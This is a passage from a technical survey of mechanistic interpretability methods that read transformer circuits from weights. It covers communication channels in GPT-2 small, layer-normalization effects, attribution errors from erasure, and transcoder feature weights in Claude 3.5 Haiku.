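The researchers call these narrow connections communication channels. To test whether the model uses them, they set one strength sᵢ to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices from the remaining parts, and ran the edited model. They measured an inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. For example, 80% attention to "Mary" and 10% to the first "John" gives a score of 0.7.

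Deleting the part with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. Each edit changed one part of one head and left the other inhibition heads intact, so reductions of this size are consistent with a main channel.

In another experiment, the researchers kept only one part of each inhibition head. When they kept the parts that composed most strongly with the mover head, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept each head's strongest part instead, it fell to 0.04. The strongest parts have the most weight in the average above but contribute almost nothing to the connection in these heads, which helps explain why the scores for whole heads were so uninformative.

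### Steering the mover head

Since each part writes along a single line, the researchers could replace a head's entire output with any point on that line. They did this for 200 prompts, half of which mentioned the correct name first. Moving one way along the line of 8.10.1 made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The channel therefore carries a position in the text rather than a particular name. The researchers did not get this control from random heads or from parts outside the channels.

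The duplicate token channel worked similarly. Adding or removing its signal at one of the two names, just before the inhibition heads, changed which name the mover head avoided.

Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce a misleading effect. Merullo and colleagues therefore swapped the contents of the inhibition channels between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits and reversed the model's choice in 35% of cases. The channels' directions, found in the weights, worked almost as well as one that Makelov and colleagues had optimized for the task, which achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. Their baseline achieved −8% and 0%.

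### Longer lists

A signal for "first" or "second" might also help the model keep track of longer lists. Merullo and colleagues tested this with their Laundry List task. Each prompt names some objects to buy, then lists all but one of them again in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each length from 3 to 20 objects. GPT-2 small did worse as the lists grew, and it tended to choose the last object whether or not that was correct.

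Moving along a single line could direct the mover head only to the first or last object. The researchers then combined one part from each of three inhibition heads, leaving out head 7.3, and tried settings throughout the resulting three-dimensional space. Different regions of this space directed the mover head to different positions in the list. The regions shrank as the lists grew, and they began to break up at around nine or ten objects. The researchers think this limited capacity partly explains why the model fails on long lists.

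Setting the three parts to the region for the correct answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This is not a practical way to improve the model, because choosing the region requires knowing the position of the correct answer. But the gains show that the channel affects the model's output as well as where one head attends. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also struggled with long lists, but the researchers did not test whether they use the same mechanism.

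### No narrow channel for keys

The method did not find a comparable channel for K-composition. No part of previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its composition with induction head 5.5, although experiments had shown that the two heads interact.

One possible explanation is that this connection has to carry more information. An inhibition head only needs to signal one of a few positions, and a single number can be enough for that. An induction head's keys have to identify the previous token, which could be any of thousands. That information would probably be spread over many directions, so no single part would score much higher than the rest. If so, the failure shows that the channel isn't narrow, but the heads may still be strongly connected. Merullo and colleagues do not test this explanation.

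The method also has a problem with queries and keys in the many newer models that use rotary position embeddings. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, so each head has one fixed QK matrix. Rotary embeddings instead rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so a head's QK matrix differs for each distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues suggest scoring W_Q and W_K separately in such models but did not try it.

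### Recovering the circuit from weights

Researchers can also use the split scores to search for circuits. Merullo and colleagues started from part 7.9.6 of an inhibition head and scored its connections with heads in earlier and later layers, without running the model. The heads from the known circuit stood out much more clearly than with unsplit scores, and the researchers recovered much of the circuit this way.

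The researchers did not discover this circuit from weights alone. They already knew that 7.9.6 belonged to an inhibition head and which other heads to expect, and they judged by eye which ones stood out. Someone who had only the weights would have to choose a starting point among 144·64 = 9,216 parts and then work out what the resulting circuit does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) similarly argues that, in general, methods that read circuits from weights are powerful when researchers know in advance which behaviour to explain, but do not account for everything a model contains.

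Merullo and colleagues also looked for unknown connections by searching for parts that compose strongly with the query side of mover head 9.9. They found four heads that nobody had linked to copying before. One part of head 8.3, called 8.3.0, had a higher composition score than any part of the inhibition heads, but deleting it changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

Running the model on web text suggested a different role for head 8.3. It often attended to earlier words that could plausibly come next. In a test with 84 verb-object pairs, it gave about 35% of its attention to objects that suited the verb and about 5% to those that didn't. For example, after "I saw the book. I am reading the", it attended strongly to "book", but much less if the verb was "eating". When the researchers steered the model along the output direction of 8.3.0, the mover head's attention to the words that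 8.3 had selected rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect varied between examples.

The researchers therefore found an interesting head by examining the weights, but they could not tell from its score what the head does or whether it matters for the names task.

The inhibition channel also appears in Pythia-160m, another small language model. The researchers experimentally found an inhibition head, 6.6, and a mover head, 9.5. In the weights, one part, 6.6.2, again dominated the connection between them. An induction head also composed strongly with this part through its values.

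### Comparing the spaces that heads use

The most direct attempt since then to improve on the composition score is by Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Their method compares the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional space that another head reads. It first finds the two directions, one from each space, that are closest to each other. It then finds the closest two that are perpendicular to the first ones, and continues until it has 64 pairs. If θᵢ is the angle between the directions in pair i, the score is

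PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

If two heads share some directions exactly and the rest are perpendicular, PK equals the number of shared directions. Unlike the composition score, it doesn't depend on how strongly each head uses them.

For example, suppose an earlier head writes along one direction with strength 10 and along a second with strength 1. A later head reads two directions equally strongly, one of which the earlier head also writes. The composition score is 0.70 if the shared direction is the strong one and 0.07 if it is the weak one, while PK is 1 in both cases. PK is therefore better at finding a weak but meaningful signal, but it also scores a shared direction just as highly when neither head uses it much.

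Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula gives an average PK of 64²/768, or 5.33, for two random 64-dimensional spaces in GPT-2 small's stream, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. If the two spaces shared one direction exactly, PK would rise to about 6.2, so even a narrow channel should be visible. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating the formula as a strict significance test, because trained weights can depart from it even for pairings that don't correspond to any step in the model's computation.

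In GPT-2 small, the links with the highest PK included those from inhibition head 8.10 to several mover heads, and those from previous-token heads, such as 4.11, to the keys of induction heads. Fewer of the links to induction heads showed up with the composition score. This fits the idea that K-composition uses many directions, since PK adds up the overlap across all of them.

To compare the methods more systematically, the researchers labelled 36 of the model's 144 heads with roles from the names task. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers and used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the top of the ranking picked out labelled heads. This area is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels.

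| Method | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Composition score using only the matrices that write to and read from the stream | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |

The ordinary composition score was barely better than chance on average, and PK was clearly better but far from perfect. For values, a general measure of similarity between matrices scored 0.428, higher than all three. PK also had the highest average in two other models, BLOOM-560M (0.268, compared with 0.141 for the composition score) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251, compared with 0.190).

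The test counts labelled heads rather than correct links, so a pair of labelled heads improves the result even if the two don't communicate. It also penalizes real connections that serve other tasks. PK also missed some known links. A diagram of its 30 strongest links for each kind of composition left out those from duplicate token and induction heads to the keys of an inhibition head.

The diagram led to one new finding. Many links ran into or out of head 4.7, which suggested that the head passes information on without moving it between positions. Running the model confirmed that 4.7 mostly attends to its own position. It isn't clear how much this matters, because the residual stream already carries information forward at each position.

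These scores all leave out MLP layers, and Yamagiwa and colleagues tested them only on models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many newer models also share key and value weights between heads, which makes it harder to tell the heads apart.

### Adding data to the weights

Other recent methods for finding circuits require running the model. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses singular value decomposition, but applies it to gradients from many paraphrases of a prompt. It then ranks heads and MLP layers by how much they contribute to the patterns the gradients share.

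*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) starts with a model's weights and then tests which parts of them affect performance. The researchers trained attention-only models with one head per layer on a task that requires two induction steps in a row. They projected the trained weights onto a small set of structures predicted by a theory of how such models learn, then removed the structures that didn't affect performance. The remaining circuits contained a few extra directions that a search treating each head as a unit would miss. These directions slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

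Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, a model that takes a network of nodes and connections as input, to recognize circuits. The nodes are a transformer's attention heads and MLP layers, and each connection between them has a virtual weight. As well as the virtual weights, the graph network receives activations and gradients from pairs of prompts. It passes information between related connections because the effect of changing one connection can depend on another that enters the same component. Methods that score each pair of heads separately can't represent this dependence.

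The researchers used small transformers trained to carry out known programs, so they knew which connections belonged to the true circuit. They trained the graph network on 25 model-task pairs and tested it on 16 others. For each test case, they measured roughly how often a connection from the true circuit ranked above one from outside it. The median was 0.946, or 0.926 when connections could not exchange information.

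A second method in the paper relies more on weights. It scores each connection using fixed features of its virtual weight, but researchers must fit the scoring rule separately for each model and task by running the model with some connections disabled. Its median was 0.950, and an existing gradient-based method did better than both methods. The second method's median fell to 0.887 when the measure was calculated differently.

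High rankings also don't guarantee an accurate circuit, because the true circuit contains a median of only 5.7% of the connections. In a model with 262 connections, about 15 would belong to the circuit. If 5% of the other 247 rank too high, they add about 12 wrong connections near the top. When Tan and colleagues limited each predicted circuit to the size of the true one, a median of 53% of the connections the graph network selected were correct, and it found 46% of the true circuit's connections. For the method that relies more on weights, the figures were 50% and 49%.

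## GPT-2 small: paths that cross an MLP layer or a normalization step

Composition scores leave out MLP layers, layer normalization and any later layers that cancel what earlier ones wrote. Researchers have measured how much these omissions matter and, in some cases, found workarounds.

### A table that starts after the first MLP

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) interpret head 10.7 of GPT-2 small as a pair of token tables. This head makes the model less likely to repeat words. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

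In a one-layer model, such tables start from the embedding matrix W_E. That works badly in GPT-2 small, which uses the same numbers for its embedding and its unembedding. This makes the direct path W_Eᵀ W_E, a symmetric table that can't promote "Obama" after "Barack" without promoting "Barack" after "Obama" equally. The table also has a large diagonal, so it tends to predict that the current token will repeat. The first MLP layer appears to supply a more useful vector for each token. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the embedding from the stream just after this layer, the model's loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

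They therefore replaced W_E with an "effective embedding", the output of the first MLP layer with the first attention layer switched off. Without attention, this output depends only on the token at that position. One can run all 50,000 or so tokens through the layer once and collect the outputs as the columns of a matrix, E₀. Nobody has to approximate the nonlinear function inside the MLP, because E₀ has a column for every possible token. The two tables are

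OV: W_U W_OV E₀,

QK: W_U W_QK E₀.

Each row of this QK table stands for the token the model is about to predict at the destination, not the token already there, so the query is an unembedding vector.

If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal of the OV table should be strongly negative. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". In the QK table, each predicted token's highest score should be with itself, and this is true for 95.72% of them.

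McDougall and colleagues tested whether the large diagonal in the QK result was just a product of the shared embedding, since a head that simply matches similar vectors would also produce one. When they used E₀ for the queries as well, the diagonal stood out much less, so the head doesn't just look for copies of the current token.

### What the effective embedding leaves out

The tables assume that a source position holds information only about its own token, and that the layers between the first MLP and head 10.7 don't change that information. They also assume that the query contains a single predicted token.

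Despite these simplifications, the OV table describes the head's behavior fairly well. McDougall and colleagues looked at pairs of positions in web text where the head gave the source more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. When it was in the top ten but not first, the most suppressed token was usually closely related, such as "prison" for "prisons".

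The QK table is less faithful. The researchers took cases where the head was especially useful and kept only the part of each key's input that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. When they instead used a vector that had passed through all the layers before head 10.7, with each position attending only to itself and the start of the text, the median fall was 0.06. The layers in between therefore affect the head's attention to a token, even without any context.

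The queries were harder to account for. When the researchers recomputed the head's attention using only the unembedding directions of the tokens in the text, they recovered 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. After adding related words and fitting two corrections for every token in the vocabulary, they recovered 61%.

The paper's main figure of 76.9% is higher because it comes from a different test. The researchers kept the head's real attention pattern but discarded its output from all source tokens except the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly. For each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's logit. The result is strong evidence that head 10.7 mostly suppresses copying, but it doesn't show that the QK table can predict where the head attends.

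*Successor Heads* (2023) also starts from the first MLP's output, passing it through heads that turn a number into the next one. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) starts there too, because it "gives better results" than the raw embedding, and finds a head that turns an object into its broader category.

The method doesn't extend to later MLP layers on real text. Their input depends on the rest of the text as well as the current token, so no list of tokens covers every possible input. Transcoders are another way to trace paths through those layers.

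### The part of layer normalization that depends on the input

For a stream x, GPT-2's layer normalization computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ is the mean of the stream's entries and σ is their standard deviation. The model learns γ and β, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the next layer multiplies the result by a matrix W, it computes

W·LN(x) = (1/σ)·(W D C) x + Wβ,

where D is a diagonal matrix holding γ, and C is a fixed matrix that subtracts the mean. Researchers can therefore replace W with W D C and treat Wβ as a bias. Only the division by σ is left, because σ depends on the stream at that position.

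This doesn't affect comparisons between components that the same layer reads at the same position, because σ is the same for all of them. It also doesn't affect the rankings within each column of the OV table for head 10.7, because dividing a column by a positive number preserves its order. But in the QK table, the entries in a row belong to different source tokens, which could have different scales, so McDougall and colleagues gave all the key inputs the same length.

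Comparing paths through different layers is harder, as Elhage and colleagues warned. Suppose an early head has equal virtual weights to two later heads. If σ is 2 where the first reads the stream and 8 where the second does, the first receives a signal four times as strong. σ is likely to be larger in later layers, because the stream tends to grow as layers add to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model. σ also changes from text to text, so no single correction makes the weights comparable.

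### GPT-2 without normalization

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the problem by changing the model. They replaced σ with a fixed number, its average at the time of replacement, which makes the normalization step linear. Replacing σ everywhere at once ruins GPT-2, so they changed one normalization step at a time and trained the model a little further after each change. They also penalized differences in σ between positions. The process took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on the model's size.

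The table gives the loss on held-out web text. The middle column is the fairest comparison, because those models had the same amount of extra training.

| Model | Original | Extra training only | Normalization removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Removing normalization raises the loss by 0.01 to 0.07, and longer training did not close the gap. The one serious failure was on The Pile, a broader collection of text, where the altered GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. A handful of sequences caused this, and the median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. After the researchers filtered out sequences with tokens that never occurred in the web text, the averages were 2.40 and 2.37.

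The altered models allow a test of direct logit attribution, a common estimate of how much a component contributes to a prediction. The method multiplies the component's output by the unembedding and uses the value of σ recorded on the input. The true direct effect is the change in the logits when one subtracts the component's output from the final stream and normalizes again.

A stream with two entries shows why a component's attribution can differ from its true direct effect. For simplicity, suppose normalization divides the stream by its length. The final stream is (3, 4), with length 5, and one component contributed (3, 0). If a token's logit is the second entry after normalization, it equals 4/5 = 0.8. The component added nothing to that entry, so its attribution is zero. But without the component, the stream is (0, 4), with length 4, and the logit rises to 1. The component's true direct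 effect is therefore −0.2, entirely because it changes the normalization scale.

Baroni and colleagues found that the error for the attention heads of the original GPT-2 small averaged 49% of the average true effect. In the version without normalization, the error was zero, as it must be when the last step is linear.

The scale matters most for what the researchers call confidence neurons. These neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but change all logits by about the same amount, so their direct effect leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged. They act mainly by making the stream vector longer, which increases σ. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability between them. Doubling σ halves both logits and reduces that share to 73%. Switching off the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium changed the original model's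 loss but had no effect once normalization was removed. The models without normalization were also overconfident, although the researchers suspect that disabling this mechanism is only part of the reason.

The rest of the model is still nonlinear even when the last step is exact. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. Normalization was suspected to be a main cause of its errors, but removing it did not improve the estimates. The remaining errors probably come from the softmax and the MLPs. The altered models also differ from the originals in other ways (for example, fewer of their heads give a large share of attention to the first token), so findings about their weights may not carry over to the ordinary GPT-2.

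### A signal that later heads erase

Even when the last step is exact, a component's direct weight to the output covers only one of its paths. Suppose a head writes a vector c, and the unembedding row u turns it into a contribution of uᵀc = 6 to some token's logit. If later heads read c and write −0.9c, they contribute −5.4, and the total is 0.6. The full path expansion gets this total right because it includes the paths through the later heads, which a list of direct weights leaves out.

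Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers of eight heads and a stream of 512 entries. They measured how much of a head's output b is present in a vector a with the ratio

a·b / ‖b‖².

The ratio is 1 if b is fully present and 0 if nothing of it is left. It is negative if a points against b.

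For head 0.2, the ratio between the stream and the head's output stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer each cancelled part of head 0.2's output, together removing about 91% of it.

The six heads might have written in that direction regardless of what head 0.2 did. To test this, the researchers subtracted head 0.2's output from the stream that these heads read for their values and changed nothing else. The ratio after the layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure is V-composition with a negative sign.

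Head 0.2's direct contribution to the model's choice between its top two tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing heads. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what head 0.2 seemed to contribute.

The researchers then wrote prompts designed to mislead direct logit attribution. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model predicts "bottom" over "top". According to the attribution, head 0.2 contributes to this prediction. But its apparent contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, while those of the four other heads with the highest attributions changed a great deal. Head 0.2's output happens to point towards "bottom" on almost any text, so the head isn't using the prompt to work out the answer.

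The erasure makes a large net effect unlikely. The swap alone can't rule out an effect, since a constant push towards "bottom" could still influence the prediction. Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one small model. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and replacing activations to measure both direct and indirect effects.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds that cancellation by later heads can give a direct score the wrong sign. A direct score can also miss a head's contribution entirely if the head's output points towards the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

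### Deletion and repair in other models

Erasure is sometimes visible in the weights. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined neurons that fire on particular tokens. For over 80% of them, the output weights point away from the tokens that trigger them, so the neurons remove the current token from the residual stream while adding information about the next one.

Erasure also complicates experiments that remove components, because removing a component also stops the erasure of its output. In the example above, removing the first head lowers the result by only 0.6, although the head's direct contribution was 6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar gaps for many late heads in the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token. A few neurons often provided much of it, but which neurons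 did so varied between prompts.

Normalization contributes here too. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the scale factor from S to S′ and enlarges every remaining logit. If the head's output no longer contributes anything and no other component changes, the logit of the correct token changes by

(S/S′ − 1)·logit − (S/S′)·(direct effect of the head).

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that the change in scale alone offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

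Head 10.7 is another source of repair. On the names task, McDougall and colleagues removed three mover heads, which left 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, with less to suppress. These two heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. The rest came largely from backup heads, which start copying the correct name when the mover heads stop. The researchers looked for the connection in the weights by multiplying

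E₀ᵀ W_OVᵀ W_QK E₀,

with W_OV from a mover head and W_QK from a later head. The signs came out as expected: when a mover head copies a name, the suppressing heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. However, most backup heads behaved much the same after the researchers removed the name's unembedding direction from the signal. The backup heads must rely on other directions, which have no token labels.

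The evidence from larger models is less specific. Csordás and colleagues compared each layer's output with the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. After the earliest layers, the outputs of most layers in the first half opposed the stream, and those in the second half reinforced it. This suggests a lot of erasure, but the measure doesn't show which earlier component's output a layer removes. It can also miss new information that the layer writes at the same time.

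Oskin's measurements also suggest that early signals rarely reach the output unchanged. In a 12-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end, compared with up to eight tenths for one written in the last third. Removing the components that contributed most to a prediction lowered its logit by only 42 to 50% of the amount expected from their direct contributions. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net total in its favour.

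Opposing contributions on this scale are not necessarily erasure, which requires one component to respond to another, as in GELU-4L. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppress a competing token, but found none, and attributes most of the cancellation to general maintenance of the residual stream. This finding is hard to reconcile with head 10.7, which does suppress particular tokens, although Oskin examined single neurons and attention channels rather than whole heads.

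## Claude 3.5 Haiku: weights between learned features

The exact token table for GPT-2 small's first MLP layer has no counterpart in later layers. One can still end each path at a neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, if a neuron fires on both legal citations and Korean text, a large weight from it to a later neuron doesn't show which of the two matters there.

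Sparse autoencoders find features with clearer meanings, but each of these features is usually spread over many neurons. A path from a feature before an MLP layer to one after it therefore runs through many nonlinear functions, and its strength changes from text to text. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature in an experiment on one text. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature has this effect in other texts.

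### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, which computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here x is the MLP layer's input, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature's row in W_enc, called its encoder vector, determines what the feature responds to. Its column in W_dec, called its decoder vector, is what the feature writes to the stream when it is active.

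A transcoder has the same form as an MLP layer but is much wider. For GPT-2 small, it has 24,576 features in place of 3,072 neurons. Training minimizes

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The squared term trains the transcoder to match the MLP layer's output, and the sum penalizes feature activity so that only a few features are active on each token. A sparse autoencoder instead learns to reproduce its input, so it can show what the activations contain but not how the MLP layer transforms them.

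To check whether transcoder features are interpretable, the researchers examined 50 of them from one layer of Pythia-410M, mixed with 50 sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the sparse autoencoder features.

### A fixed weight times an activation

Suppose feature j in a later layer has the encoder vector eⱼ. Before the ReLU, its value is eⱼ · x plus a constant. Since x is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model wrote to the stream, an earlier MLP layer with input x′ contributes eⱼ · MLP(x′). If the transcoder is a good approximation, one can replace MLP(x′) with the sum of its active features' decoder vectors dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation:

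eⱼ · MLP(x′) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The attribution of feature j to feature i is therefore zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ). The activation zᵢ depends on the input. The dot product, which is the same for every input, is a virtual weight like the one between two neurons.

The derivation assumes that feature j is active, because otherwise the ReLU outputs zero regardless of what the source contributes. It also treats layer normalization as multiplication by a constant that the researchers estimate for each input.

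The same multiplication works with token embeddings. The product W_Eᵀ eⱼ, which the researchers call a de-embedding, has one number per vocabulary token, measuring how much that token's embedding directly activates the feature. For one first-layer feature, the highest tokens included "kowski", "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

### Identifying a feature without reading its examples

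Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to identify randomly chosen features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They looked at which features were active at each position of a prompt, but not at the prompt's tokens.

One of these features was strongly active at token 37 in one prompt. Two first-layer features at the same token contributed a lot, and the de-embeddings of both pointed to semicolons. Attention heads brought in contributions from earlier tokens. A feature at token 36 had years such as 1973 and 1967 at the top of its de-embedding, and one at token 31 had an opening bracket. To interpret a seventh-layer feature at token 35, the researchers looked up its largest fixed weights from the first layer, which came from two surname features, one English and one Eastern European.

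They guessed that the unknown feature fires on semicolons in citations, then looked at the texts that activated it most and found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" and similar examples. They had used attributions to find the features that mattered on this prompt, and the fixed weights to interpret them.

The researchers also studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A small number of transcoder features from the eleventh layer preserved this ability better than the same number of neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added a 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally.

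### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen and colleagues used a different design, the cross-layer transcoder, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. Each feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. If aᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ(ℓ) is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

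ŷ(ℓ) = Σ aᵢ dᵢ(ℓ), summed over all features i in layers 1 to ℓ.

The cross-layer transcoder shortens the paths, because models often strengthen the same information in successive layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer.

The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, the researchers replaced all the MLP layers with a version that has 10 million features. The modified model had the same top prediction as the original half the time on a set of prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the researchers study a single prompt, they add the remaining errors back as constants so that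 the output matches the original model's exactly.

The virtual weight between a source s in layer ℓ_s and a target t in layer ℓ_t takes in everything the source writes before the target reads the stream:

V_st = (Σ d_s(ℓ)) · e_t, summed over ℓ from ℓ_s to ℓ_t − 1.

Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes (1, 0) at layer 3, (2, 1) at layer 4 and (0, 1) at layer 5. A target in layer 6 with encoder vector (2, −1) reads the sum (3, 2), so the virtual weight is 6 − 2 = 4. If the same target were in layer 5, it would read (3, 1), and the weight would be 5.

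### Large weights between features that never meet

Virtual weights apply to all inputs, so Ameisen and colleagues hoped to use them as a general map of how features interact, but the results were hard to interpret. In the 18-layer model, they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

Weights like these are called interference weights, and they arise because the features' directions overlap. All the features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active on the same token.

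To see how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 features of the 18-layer model that were involved in addition problems. They computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features, then checked about 150 million tokens to see which pairs were ever active together. Most weights were small, and at many of these small sizes, fewer than 10% of the pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

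This suggests that those weights are useless but doesn't prove it, because they might matter for a rare text outside the sample. Negative weights are even harder to judge, because if a source strongly inhibits a target, the weight itself may be the reason the two are never active together.

### Reweighting by shared activity

Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. With i as the source, j as the target and E as the average over all tokens, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

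ERAᵢⱼ = E[1(aⱼ > 0) aᵢ] Vᵢⱼ,

where 1(aⱼ > 0) is one when the target is active and zero otherwise. Weak activations often have unclear meanings, so the researchers prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is the target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERAᵢⱼ = (E[aⱼ aᵢ] / E[aⱼ]) Vᵢⱼ.

Suppose the virtual weight is 2 and the two features have these activations on four tokens:

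| Token | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

For ERA, only tokens 1 and 2 contribute, and the result is (4 + 2)/4 · 2 = 3. For TWERA, the average product is (24 + 4)/4 = 7 and the average target activation is 8/4 = 2, so the result is 7/2 · 2 = 7. If the source were active only on token 3, both values would be zero, no matter how large the virtual weight was.

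ERA measures how much a connection contributes on an average token, while TWERA measures how much it contributes when the target feature is active, so they give different results for rare features. Adding 396 tokens on which neither feature is active reduces ERA to 0.03 but leaves TWERA at 7.

When the researchers sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. The new list kept two sensible connections from the original, one to a similar game feature and one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

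But besides removing bad weights, TWERA gave high values to many connections with tiny virtual weights, because their features are so often active together. That can happen because both features respond to the same words, without one affecting the other. TWERA also misses inhibition. If a source silences its target every time, the product of their activations is always zero, and so is TWERA. Neither measure tests whether a weight helps the model's predictions. Researchers later tested this directly in a one-layer model.

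### How Haiku adds two numbers

Interference is also less of a problem when one looks only at features active on one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense without reweighting.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features detect the last digits and others the approximate sizes of the numbers. These feed "lookup" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. That feature has positive weights to features for sums ending in 5. Other features represent a sum of around 92, and combining this estimate with the last digit gives 95.

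The lookup features are necessary because a single feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before its threshold, such a feature's value would be f(a) + g(b), where f and g depend on one number each. But

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)].

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it could not represent "the sum is 5".

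Experiments mostly supported this account. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing those for a final 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6.

Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could see what each feature does on every possible problem. When they had only ordinary text to go by, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. Some labels for features on less orderly subjects are probably wrong in similar ways, and a virtual weight between two mislabelled features is misleading even if the weight itself is correct.

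### Paths through attention

The virtual weights above leave out everything that attention moves between tokens. If head h carries a source's output d_s from position p to a target at position q, the contribution is

a_s · A(q, p) · (e_tᵀ W_OV d_s),

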